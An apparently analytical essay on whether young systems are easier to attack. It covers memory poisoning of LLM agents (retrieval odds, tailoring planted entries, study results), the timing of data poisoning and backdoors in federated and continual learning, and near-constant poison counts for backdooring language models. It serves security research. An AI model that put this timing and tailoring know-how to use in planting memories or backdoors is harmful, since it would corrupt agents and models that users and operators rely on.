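In the model, everyone is a newcomer on the first day, and newcomers cooperate with each other, so the first members gain established status without the dues required of someone who joins a day later. The model gives each player only one name at a time, but if an attacker could hold several, the first day would be the easiest time to acquire them.

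Communities could instead charge an entry fee, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats will exclude poorer honest people. They prefer identifiers that each person can get only once per community in a lifetime. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the new identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The community then knows that each identifier belongs to a different person, but not even the intermediary knows whose it is. This solves the problem by bringing back a trusted central authority, as Douceur's result would lead one to expect.

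Without identifiers that are hard to replace, a network never fully leaves its cold start, because anyone with a bad record can rejoin under a new identity. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, call this whitewashing and found that it weakens cooperative strategies that would otherwise be stable. Attackers can also do the opposite and age their accounts before using them, which exploits the trust that a mature network gives to old accounts.

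### Three attacks on new networks

CoiledCoin, a cryptocurrency launched in January 2012, lasted only days before an attacker overpowered it. Like Bitcoin, it allocated influence by computing power, not by number of accounts, so fake identities gave an attacker no advantage. But the operator of Eligius, a group of Bitcoin miners, controlled far more computing power than CoiledCoin's honest users and used it to stop the currency from working. The attack took little extra computation because CoiledCoin's design let miners use the same work for both Bitcoin and CoiledCoin.

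The currency's youth explains this attack, but only because a new currency had so little honest computing power behind it. Missing identity checks don't explain it, since the system was never meant to have any. Attackers also overpowered Ethereum Classic three times in August 2020, when it was about four years old. In both cases, an outsider could obtain more computing power than the honest miners were using.

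Missing registration checks were the main problem at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The security company Wiz reported that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, or 88 agents per person, and that nothing limited how quickly someone could register more. Some of these people may have had honest reasons to run several agents. Without a limit, a script could have created a million accounts as easily in the network's fifth year as in its first week. But because the network was new, such accounts made up a larger share of the total, and its newness probably also explains why nobody had added a limit yet.

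Both causes contributed at ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills", which are add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless skill that imitated a malicious one, then faked downloads until it was the most popular on the site, and real developers installed it. This worked because the site counted downloads without checking who made them, which would be a flaw in a marketplace of any age. But a few thousand fake downloads were enough to reach the top only because ClawHub was so new that no honest skill had many more.

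## Is an AI agent with an empty memory easier to poison?

A newly installed AI agent has an empty memory, so if an attacker plants a memory on its first day, no legitimate entries compete with it. Similarly, when ClawHub was new, no legitimate skill had enough downloads to compete with a fake one. But an agent looks up only a few memories for each task, rather than averaging them all as a shop averages ratings. Older memories therefore protect it only if they affect which entries it looks up or what it does with them.

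Many assistants keep a separate memory for each user, so every new user starts with an empty one, however old the product is. A memory that colleagues share is empty only when their organisation starts using the assistant.

### Writing, retrieval and acting

A planted memory does harm only if the agent stores it, the memory system selects it for a later task, and the agent acts on it (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*).

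In the writing step, the agent or a separate program decides what to keep from a session. It usually summarises or rewrites the material and drops much of it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four occasions for writing. Someone may tell the agent to remember something, or the agent may have a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. It may also condense a conversation that has grown too long to read at once, or turn a completed task into a procedure for next time. In all but the first case, the model chooses what to keep. Because it reads web pages, emails and documents along with the user's messages, it can store a stranger's text next to the user's preferences.

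Retrieval is necessary because a model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. The system ranks the stored entries by how well they match the task and gives the model the top few, often between 3 and 20. Some systems compare words or characters, while others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning, so that "flight" and "plane ticket" count as similar. A system may also favour recent entries.

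In the last step, the model reads the selected entries together with the user's request. It may follow a planted entry, ignore it or give other content more weight. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the steps separately. Assistants running on GPT-5.5 stored false memories about their users in up to 99.8 percent of attempts. When a later conversation brought up such a memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of tests, depending on the model.

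Honest memories compete with a planted one mainly at retrieval, because the agent retrieves only a few entries at a time. They can also influence how the agent acts, since it may read honest and planted entries together. They have the least influence on what the agent saves, which depends mostly on the current session.

### The arithmetic of retrieval

Suppose a memory holds $n$ benign entries and one planted entry, and the system retrieves $k$ of them. If every entry is equally likely to rank anywhere, the probability that the planted one is among those retrieved is

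$$\min\left(1, \frac{k}{n+1}\right)$$

If an agent retrieved $k = 5$ memory entries at random, it would be certain to retrieve a planted entry when the memory held no more than four others. The probability would fall to about 10 percent with 50 benign entries and 0.5 percent with 1,000. An empty memory would therefore be very easy to poison, and a large one would be almost safe.

But the system ranks entries by relevance. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the planted entry and nine of the 1,000 benign entries concern the user's bank. If these ten entries rank above all the others, in random order among themselves, the planted one has a 5 in 10 chance of being in the top five. The other 991 benign entries add no protection, because the chance would be the same without them.

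If an attacker tailors the planted entry to the expected question and it matches more closely than the nine benign entries do, it ranks first every time. The formula is therefore more realistic if $n$ counts only the benign entries that match the question about as well as the planted one. That number can be zero even in a memory with years of entries, if the user has never raised the subject before.

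### A hospital agent with six earlier entries

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, compared an empty memory with one that already held entries. Their agent answers questions about patient records, and all the hospital's staff share its memory. The attack aimed to make the agent return another patient's data when someone asked about the length of a particular patient's last stay in intensive care. They tried 50 wordings of the attack, all on this one question. Each attempt planted two entries, and the agent retrieved three entries when it answered.

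When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Sunil and colleagues then gave the agent six earlier entries, two about the same patient and four about unrelated health questions. The success rate fell to 6.67 percent on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

That is more protection than six entries should give through numbers alone. If the system had picked three of the eight entries at random, at least one planted entry would have been among them 64 percent of the time. On GPT-4o-mini, this happened only about 27 percent of the time. The system ranked entries by how few character changes would turn them into the question. The planted entries named a second patient, whom the question didn't mention, so the two honest entries about the right patient matched the question more closely. If those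 two always took two of the three places, and the last place went at random to one of the other six entries, a planted entry would get it a third of the time. That is close to what happened, which suggests that most of the protection came from the two relevant entries.

Retrieving more entries made the attack succeed more often:

| Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
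| 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The tests with five and ten retrieved entries used four planted entries instead of two. The extra entries probably explain little of the rise, because Sunil and colleagues found that planting four made no significant difference when the agent retrieved only three.

The GPT-4o-mini result for ten entries also shows that honest and planted entries compete in the last step. The memory held six honest entries and four planted ones, so the agent read all ten. The attack succeeded only 38 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when the memory held only two planted entries. The honest entries didn't stop the agent from reading the planted ones, but they may have shown the model the correct way to look up this patient.

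Sunil and colleagues' experiment is too small to support their conclusion that a real hospital system, which may hold millions of records, would be much harder to attack. The protection seems to have come from legitimate entries about one patient, and even a huge memory may have none about a patient who has just been admitted.

The numbers are also rough. A rate of 6.67 percent, or 1 in 15, isn't a whole number of successes out of 50, so some rates probably come from a different number of runs. In the Llama tests, the memory also kept later queries, so it soon held more than its initial six entries.

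### An agent with 50 past conversations

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted content through much longer stretches of work, using five open-source memory systems. Their agent carried out an average of 22 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks per run. The attacker acted only once, by planting a piece of text, such as a line in an email, that the agent read during the first task.

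One set of runs began with an empty memory, and another began after the agent had stored about 50 ordinary conversations, such as a request for documentaries to watch. The table shows how these conversations changed the percentage of later tasks in which the system retrieved planted content and the percentage in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Retrieved planted content: empty → with history | Later tasks affected: empty → with history |
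|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 → 37.98 | 8.24 → 4.66 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 → 5.32 | 2.73 → 1.54 |
| Letta | 55.66 → 7.94 | 14.29 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 → 19.38 | 6.43 → 2.58 |
| Memora | 74.42 → 44.18 | 8.44 → 5.32 |

Both percentages fell in every system, but the attack still affected later tasks in four of the five. Although only a small percentage of tasks were affected, many runs included at least one of them. With Memora, the share of such runs fell only from 60 to 45 percent.

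The past conversations had little to do with the tasks, so this experiment tests the effect of the number of memories better than the hospital experiment does. Having more memories did help, though less than the simple formula predicts. A-MEM stores each session as a note and retrieves five notes. With 50 unrelated notes and one planted note, the formula gives a 10 percent chance of retrieving the planted note, but A-MEM retrieved planted content for 38 percent of later tasks. This is presumably because a planted note about sending payments matches a banking task better than a chat about documentaries does.

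The history had almost no effect on whether the systems stored the planted content. Four of them stored it in more than 95 percent of runs with or without the history, and Mem0 did so in about half. When A-MEM or Memora retrieved planted content, the agent acted on it about 12 percent of the time, also with or without the history.

Letta, by contrast, keeps a small "core memory" that the agent sees during every task, so anything stored there doesn't have to compete for retrieval. When the memory started empty, Letta had the highest percentage of affected tasks. When it started with a history, Letta still stored the planted content somewhere in 96 percent of runs, but the agent never acted on it in a later task. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory. If they are right, a new agent using Letta is much more vulnerable than one that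 has had a few weeks of ordinary use.

### Planting the same text later

Yang and colleagues also moved the attacker's text from the first task to the middle of the run. The agent, the tasks and the text stayed the same, so this is a fairly direct test of whether timing matters. Each of these runs stayed within one area, such as banking, so the planted content was relevant to more of the tasks and the percentages are higher.

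| Memory system | Retrieved planted content: first task → midpoint | Later tasks affected: first task → midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.37 → 78.99 | 44.01 → 31.91 |
| Graphiti | 30.61 → 11.17 | 9.31 → 4.52 |
| Letta | 72.21 → 29.79 | 46.26 → 6.65 |
| Mem0 | 71.65 → 65.69 | 21.02 → 25.00 |
| Memora | 92.81 → 70.48 | 29.76 → 23.40 |

In four systems, text planted in the first task affected a larger share of later tasks than text planted at the midpoint. Mem0 was the exception, even though it retrieved the planted content slightly less often after the midpoint.

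Part of the reason may be that text planted at the midpoint has less time to lose its effect before the run ends. Yang and colleagues found that, in their longer runs, the effect of a planted memory weakened over time in four of the five systems, including Mem0. This comparison may therefore understate the advantage of planting early.

Of the 93 runs, 80 had only five or ten tasks, so the midpoint usually came after two to five tasks. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's first few memories can make a difference, but not whether a year-old memory is safer than a month-old one.

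Tailoring the text to the memory system, as in the table, often mattered more than timing. When Yang and colleagues planted an untailored version in the first task, it affected 21 percent of later tasks in A-MEM, 20 percent in Memora and 8 percent in Mem0. Tailored text planted at the midpoint affected a larger share in all three systems. In Letta and Graphiti, the untailored early text affected a larger share than the tailored midpoint text.

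### Memories with thousands of entries

Three studies directly varied the number of benign entries. In September 2026, Zang and colleagues tested memories with 100 to 3,000 entries, from which the agent retrieved five. The benign entries included the correct answers to the test questions, so the planted entry competed with relevant entries for retrieval.

The number of entries didn't affect whether the agent stored the planted one. Retrieval became less reliable as the memory grew, with the largest drop from 99 to 77 percent. Random retrieval from 3,000 entries would have returned the planted one less than 0.2 percent of the time. With that many entries, the agents still did what the attacker wanted in 59 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the setting.

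*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) increased the number of past records in two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, from 50 to 500. About a tenth of the records came from the same area as the test question. The share of answers that matched the attacker's aim fell by 11.26 to 24.76 percentage points, depending on the memory system and the language model, but was still 39 to 44 percent with 500 records.

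In an unrelated paper from May, also titled *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a single planted entry to memories of 1,000 to 7,000 benign ones. The planted entry ranked first in more than 95 percent of tests at every memory size. But they had tailored the entry to a particular phrase in the test questions, so this result applies only if the attacker can predict or influence the wording of a later question.

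Wang and colleagues also planted untailored false statements in memories of 2,000 entries. The agents stored 87 to 100 percent of these statements, but none ranked first for any test question. A well-filled memory can thus protect well against an attacker who doesn't tailor the false statements, but very little against one who does.

Two of these studies ran versions of MINJA, the attack used on the hospital agent, against much larger memories. In Zang and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 benign entries, it succeeded 48 percent of the time on average. In Wang and colleagues' tests, with 2,000, it succeeded between 1 and 26 percent of the time in the three systems that select and rewrite what they store. Sunil and colleagues' agent, with only six earlier entries, resisted it better than most of these. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models, questions and memory systems differed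 and Zang and colleagues had adapted the attack to work through outside content. But they suggest that the number of entries is a poor guide to an agent's safety.

### Is it quantity or relevance that protects?

The hospital experiment can't separate the effects of quantity and relevance, because it added relevant and irrelevant entries together. One of Zang and colleagues' tests comes closer. They planted an entry in a system that favours recent memories and then added 100 more sessions. Without these changes, the attack succeeded in 67 to 73 percent of cases. This fell to between 57 and 66 percent when the new sessions were unrelated to the planted entry, and to between 49 and 59 percent when they covered related subjects. Both quantity and relevance helped, and related sessions reduced the attack's success by roughly twice as much as unrelated ones.

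In that test the honest entries were newer than the planted one. When an attacker targets an old agent, the planted entry is the newer one, so favouring recent memories helps the attacker. Discounting old feedback had the same effect in MeritRank's simulations of a reputation system.

Relevance also affects whether an agent acts on what it retrieves. In Yang and colleagues' runs with mixed tasks, A-MEM retrieved planted content for 66 percent of tasks outside the attacker's target area, but the agent acted on it in only 3.5 percent of them. For tasks within that area, the figures were 82 percent and 22 percent.

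Some of the protection from a large memory comes with a loss of accuracy, because the system also has more trouble finding honest entries. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of records from 50 to 500, accuracy without any attack fell by 1.39 to 7.60 percentage points. The attack's success rate fell by more than that, so the larger memory didn't affect honest and poisoned retrieval equally. Still, padding a new agent's memory will probably make the agent somewhat less useful.

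Changing the search method worked better. In Gao and colleagues' main tests, Mem0 searched its memory using both keyword matching and embedding comparison. Searching by embeddings alone raised accuracy at every memory size and cut the attack's success rate with 500 records from around 40 percent to about 21 percent, which is about as much protection as having ten times as many records.

Retrieving fewer entries also protects the agent, as it did in the hospital experiment. When Zang and colleagues' agents retrieved one entry instead of five, the attack's success rate fell from 67–73 percent to 34–39 percent. An agent that reads only one entry per task will miss useful information, though Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on their fairly simple questions hardly changed once the system retrieved at least one entry.

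Dilution is a bigger obstacle when an attack needs several planted entries at once. Gao and colleagues tested attacks that spread a harmful message over several entries, each of which looks harmless by itself. If the attack needs two entries and every entry is equally likely to rank anywhere, the chance of retrieving both is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{(n+2)(n+1)}$$

for $k$ of at least 2 and no larger than the whole memory. With three entries retrieved and six benign ones in the memory, this is 11 percent, compared with 43 percent for a single planted entry. An empty memory should therefore help these attacks most.

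The evidence that an emptier memory is easier to poison is mixed. On GPT-5, with embeddings alone, the success rate of the divided attacks fell from 38 to 8 percent as the memory grew from 50 to 500 records, while that of attacks with one openly harmful entry fell from 21 to 12 percent. With the combined search method, both success rates fell by a little over a third.

### What affects writing

The number of entries already in memory has little influence on whether an agent stores another one. It made no clear difference in most of these experiments. The largest change was in Yang and colleagues' midpoint test, where Memora stored the planted content in 87 percent of runs instead of 99 percent.

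The choice of model can matter far more than whether the memory is empty. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant 200 memories meant to change how agents use tools and carry out tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of them, while GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in some of the tests. An operator who launches with a cautious model may be safer on the first day than one who runs a less cautious model with a full memory.

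The amount of other material the agent is reading also affects whether it stores planted text. Zang and colleagues placed the text among the results of a tool, such as a web search. The agent stored 75 to 83 percent of the planted memories when the tool returned one item, but 52 to 61 percent when it returned ten. At this step, the effect depends on the other contents of the session, which can be just as plentiful on an agent's first day as in its third year. Filters that check new entries against old ones are an exception, because they have nothing to check against when the memory is empty.

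Dash and colleagues compared two real agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found that agents that store and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to poison. The operator of a new agent has a reason to choose such settings, since an agent that remembers nothing about its user isn't much help. These settings would make a new agent easier to poison even if its empty memory had no effect.

### How long a planted memory lasts

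A planted memory, unlike a fake rating in an average, keeps its full content unless the system rewrites or deletes it. If the system retrieves that memory a year later, it can do as much harm as on the first day.

A planted memory can also spread. When an agent acts on it, the system may store a record of what the agent did, and that record can contain the attacker's instruction. Yang and colleagues traced such copies in all five memory systems. In A-MEM with the tailored text, 37 percent of the tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved only the original, 13 percent only copies, and 50 percent both. With the untailored text, which affected fewer tasks, copies appeared less often.

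Copying gives an early attacker an advantage like the one in Pólya's urn. A memory planted on the first day can be copied during more tasks than one planted on day 300. The copies are also newer than the original, which helps them in systems that favour recent entries. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may also make an instruction look like an established rule.

Copying didn't usually outweigh dilution. Yang and colleagues followed some agents through as many as 60 tasks. In four systems, planted content affected a smaller share of tasks after the thirtieth than during the first ten. In Letta, the share stayed at about 15 percent throughout, which is consistent with its core memory repeatedly showing the agent the same content. Letta comes closest of the five systems to meeting both conditions for an especially dangerous launch, because planting content early made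 a large difference and the effect lasted.

Dash and colleagues describe another way a planted memory could become entrenched. Some agents write their own procedures and revise them after each use. If a procedure contains a malicious step that runs without an error, the agent treats the step as tested and builds later versions around it. Dash and colleagues infer this from the design of such agents. If it happens in practice, a procedure planted in an agent's first week could be harder to remove after a year than after a day.

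Deleting a planted memory works well if it happens early enough. When Gao and colleagues removed planted entries and asked the same questions again, the agents answered correctly in 90 to 96 percent of the cases the attack had corrupted, depending on the type of attack. But these agents had done no further work that could have produced copies of the planted entries. An operator who discovers the attack after months of use would have to find every entry the planted one had influenced.

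## When is a mature system the better target?

An attacker might do better to wait before poisoning a model that keeps training. Such a model blends each input into its weights, where later training can overwrite it, so an attack made at launch may be completely gone a few months later. A memory planted in an agent's store, by contrast, stays there as a separate entry.

### Training a shared model in rounds

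Much of the research on timing uses federated learning, in which many participants train one model without handing over their data. Google has used it for Gboard, its phone keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each of them trains it on their own data and sends back the changed weights, which the server averages:

$$\theta_r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_{r,i}$$

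Here $\theta_r$ is the shared model after round $r$, $k$ is the number of participants in that round, and $\theta_{r,i}$ is the weights that participant $i$ returns. The server never receives the data, so it can't check whether a participant's photos are labeled correctly.

The server averages within a round but not across rounds. Each round starts from the previous model and changes it by gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error $L$ on the current data:

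$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

If the model estimates a single number and the error is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, this becomes $(1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$, the fixed-rate averaging rule of Bose and colleagues. Unlike a plain average, that rule soon gives old inputs almost no weight.

Larger errors also produce larger corrections. If poisoning has trained the model to label dogs as cats, every correctly labeled photo of a dog produces a large error, and training on it moves the weights back quickly.

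### Label flipping, early and late

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) compared early and late attacks on image classifiers. Fifty simulated participants, five of them malicious, trained a model for 200 rounds, with five participants in each round. The malicious participants used label flipping, giving every image of one class the label of another, for example by labeling all their dog images "cat".

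In some runs, the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, after which the model was improving more slowly. The model recognised fewer images of the attacked class during the attack but recovered quickly once the attack stopped. By the end, these models did about as well as unattacked models, though a few took an extra 50 to 100 rounds.

In other runs, the malicious participants joined only after round 75. The damage to the final model then depended mainly on who took part in the last few rounds. When round 200 included at least one malicious participant, the final model recognised fewer images of the attacked class than when it included none. The average difference was 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 24 points on a set of clothing images. In the worst case, the model recognised 51.5 percent of coats instead of 89.6 percent.

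With five malicious participants out of fifty and five places in a round, the chance that at least one gets into the last round is 42 percent. An attacker can improve these odds by being available when most honest users aren't. Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker can keep phones plugged in all day. When Tolpegin and colleagues made malicious participants more likely to be selected after round 75, recognition of the attacked class fell by more than 20 points in some settings.

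The late attacks faded quickly too, once a round included fewer malicious participants. They did more damage to the final model because training ended before honest participants could repair it. This matters when a developer trains a model for 200 rounds and then releases it. A product that keeps training has no last round, so an attack at any stage mostly harms the people using the product at the time.

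A mature model might also be easier to move. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, measured participants' updates and found that honest ones shrink as the model comes to fit the data, while poisoned ones stay about the same size. Suppose nine honest participants and one attacker each send an update of size 1 in an early round. If the honest updates all point the same way, they outweigh the attacker's by nine to one. If they later shrink to 0.1 each, they add up to only 0.9, less than the attacker's update, which is still 1.

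Wei and colleagues also found that poisoning the last 60 of 200 rounds damaged the final model more than poisoning the first 120. But the attack needed several rounds to take effect, so one that started too late failed. The damage could last 30 to 50 rounds after the attack, longer than Tolpegin and colleagues' results suggest. This may be because Wei and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, with each update having a 60 to 90 percent chance of coming from the attacker.

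### Critical learning periods

Some early problems cause permanent damage. In experiments reported in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (Yan, Wang and Li, 2021), 64 participants trained an image classifier on part of their data at first and on all of it later. If they switched to the full data later than about round 20, final accuracy stayed lower, however long they continued training. The result held for different learning rates and batch sizes. Yan and colleagues link it to a measure of how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's output. This measure rises sharply in the first rounds and then declines.

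These experiments with missing data don't show that poisoning the first 20 rounds would also do permanent damage. Every participant lacked data, so nobody could make up for the shortage, whereas in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, 90 percent of participants supplied correct labels from the first round. The missing data also lowered accuracy in general, while an attacker usually wants a particular mistake.

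In earlier work that Yan and colleagues mention, models that trained on blurred images at the start never reached full accuracy. This is closer to an attack because the images were corrupt rather than missing, but the blurring again affected the training data as a whole. An ordinary participant could do this only by supplying most of the data, which is more plausible in a service's first days than later. Early training rounds may therefore be dangerous when honest participants are scarce, even though a small minority of attackers did no lasting damage then.

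### Backdoors planted near convergence

Label flipping affects ordinary inputs, so honest data contradicts it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in the corner of a photo or an odd phrase. Honest participants rarely have examples with the trigger, so their data does little to correct the backdoor.

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested different starting points for a backdoor attack, from round 1 to round 450 of 500. The malicious participants behaved honestly until the chosen round and then poisoned their data until the end. The attack worked best when it started between rounds 100 and 200, when the model was close to convergence and further training hardly improved it. Attackers who started in round 1 poisoned more rounds but had less success, and those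 who started very late had too little time.

Waiting helped because the attackers used the shared model to design their triggers, and a nearly finished model better predicts what the final one will respond to. The triggers fooled a model trained only on clean data 77 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the poisoned model, so most of their effect did not depend on the poisoning. Much of the benefit of waiting may therefore come from studying a mature model, which would also help with evasion. The main experiments assumed that 30 percent of participants were malicious, far more than an ordinary attacker would control in a large system.

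A backdoor that an attacker plants late in training can last a long time. In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a malicious participant's model to represent images with the trigger almost exactly as it represents real images of the target class. They argue that honest training on that class then no longer conflicts with the backdoor. In 3,000 rounds of training, the backdoor persisted whether the attacker acted in rounds 2,000 to 2,010 or 2,090 to 2,100. When three attackers were selected at random between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, the backdoor was still working more than 900 rounds later, over 90 percent of the time.

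Both starting points came after two thirds of the training, so the experiment didn't test whether the same backdoor would have survived from round 10. It does show that a model with a long history of honest training can acquire a lasting backdoor in ten rounds.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tracks a backdoor as it forms during instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on example requests and answers. Ten honest participants tuned a model together for 100 rounds, but some of their data came from sources that an attacker had poisoned. When 10 percent of the data was poisoned, the final models gave the attacker's answer to 93 to nearly 100 percent of the requests that contained a trigger, such as the word "Firstly".

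Zhao and colleagues measured the backdoor's share of each round's overall update $\Delta$. They estimated its direction by subtracting the average update of participants with clean data from that of participants with poisoned data. They then split $\Delta$ into a part along this direction, $\Delta_b$, and the rest, and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_b \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \Delta_b \rVert^2}$$

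This ratio rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. It declined because the model had already learned the backdoor. Once the model gives the attacker's answer, the poisoned examples produce almost no error, so they hardly change the weights. An operator who starts inspecting updates in the later rounds could mistake the decline for recovery. But the poisoned data stayed in use throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how long the backdoor would have lasted if only the early rounds had included that data.

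### Poisoning one task in a sequence

In continual learning, a model learns one task after another, often without access to the earlier data. There is evidence that attacks on such a model do the most harm at the start. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and corrupted the images in one task, for instance by blurring them. The most harmful version corrupted only one of the two classes, so the model could learn to tell them apart by the blur instead of by what the images showed.

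When the model learned all ten classes together, the same corruption changed its accuracy on the clean classes by less than one percentage point. When it learned the tasks in sequence, poisoning the third task reduced final accuracy from 62 to 44 percent on the earlier tasks and from 64 to 50 percent on the later ones. These figures are for a training method designed to preserve the model's answers on old tasks. With another method, accuracy fell only on the earlier tasks.

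Pawlak and colleagues then poisoned each of the five tasks in turn, and poisoning the first did the most damage. The tasks were the same size, so the first was no easier for poisoned data to dominate than the others. Poisoning it was probably worse because the model learns its basic visual features on the first task and reuses them in all the later ones.

This supports the cold-start worry, but only for an attacker who controls a large part of a task. Corrupting 80 percent of the images in the chosen classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them. A company that supplies a whole batch of training data could corrupt every image, but a single user of a large service could not. Keeping some earlier examples and training on them again also weakened the attack.

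The 2026 *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* analyses methods that penalise large changes from the previous model. If an attacker poisons a steady share of tasks and pushes in a consistent direction, in some cases none of these methods can guarantee that the model converges on the right answer, however many tasks it has learned. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, a defence that compares successive updates can restore the guarantee. As in Kloft and Laskov's analysis of network traffic, a long history gives little protection against an attacker who keeps supplying a fixed share of the input.

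### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea that poisoned samples have more effect when training data is scarce. The researchers trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used more text for larger models, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

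At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the training text, as attacks on star ratings do, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the text. This counts against one possible explanation, that larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel out the extra clean text.

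A toy model suggests why. Suppose a model's output is its normal answer plus a term $w_b x_b$, where $x_b$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Under gradient descent with squared error, the change in $w_b$ is proportional to $x_b$, so clean examples don't change $w_b$ at all. If the attacker wants $w_b$ to reach a value $b$ and the normal answer is already correct, each poisoned example closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining gap. After $m$ of them,

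$$w_b = b\left(1-(1-\eta)^m\right)$$

This formula doesn't include the amount of clean data, so the result is the same whether the model has trained on a thousand clean examples or a billion. With $\eta = 0.01$, an illustrative value, 100 poisoned examples move $w_b$ 63 percent of the way and 250 move it 92 percent.

In a real network, different phrases share weights, so clean training does affect a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor they studied.

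Accumulating more state doesn't always make a system harder to attack. Honest ratings dilute fake ones, but almost no clean data counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger. Similarly, a planted memory can still be retrieved from among thousands if none of the others matches the question as well. Growth may even help the attacker, because a model that trains on 20 times as much text draws on more pages that somebody could edit, while the number of poisoned pages needed stays about the same.

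### The same model at different ages

Most of these comparisons are between different models, but Souly and colleagues also tested one model at different ages. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints saved throughout training. They took checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches of text, and trained each on up to ten batches of poisoned text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger.

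Within four batches, all three copies had learned the backdoor well, although the oldest had trained on four times as much clean text as the youngest. Four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned texts, many more than 250. The two figures are compatible because the behaviour was different and Souly and colleagues found that poison works less efficiently when many examples arrive in the same batch.

This is the best test of age here, but even the youngest copy had completed a quarter of its training. It therefore shows only that a fairly mature model is no easier to poison than a very mature one. It does not cover the first few thousand batches.

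Souly and colleagues found similar results for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a finished model with a smaller dataset, when they spread the poisoned examples evenly through the data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At each size, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language-switching backdoor work more than 80 percent of the time.

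In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, putting all the poisoned examples at the end of training generally worked better than putting them at the start, because later clean training weakened an early backdoor and, with enough clean examples, almost removed it. But when there were only 20 poisoned examples, they worked at the start and failed at the end. Poisoning at the end also required fewer poisoned examples when the model trained on 1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000.

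Clean fine-tuning made the model somewhat harder to poison, as the cold-start idea predicts. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. An attacker who can supply only a handful of examples may do best by supplying them at the start, while one who can supply a hundred may do best at the end, when fewer clean examples follow.

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, and their backdoors might not have survived the whole process of making a chatbot. When they imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost stopped working. If a product keeps training on its users' conversations after safety training, a backdoor introduced through those conversations won't go through that process unless the developer repeats it.

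### What success is worth

Even when a new system is easier to manipulate, an attacker may gain little by manipulating it. Promoting a product on a site with 200 visitors, for example, leads to few sales. A mature system has more users, holds more of their data and money, and gives its trusted members more influence.

Some attackers therefore build a good reputation before exploiting it. In Hao and colleagues' simulation, the attackers trained honestly for the first 100 or 200 rounds. In a marketplace, building a reputation can even be profitable. A seller who makes 200 real sales at a profit of 2 dollars each earns 400 dollars and good reviews, and can then take payment for a hundred expensive cameras and disappear.

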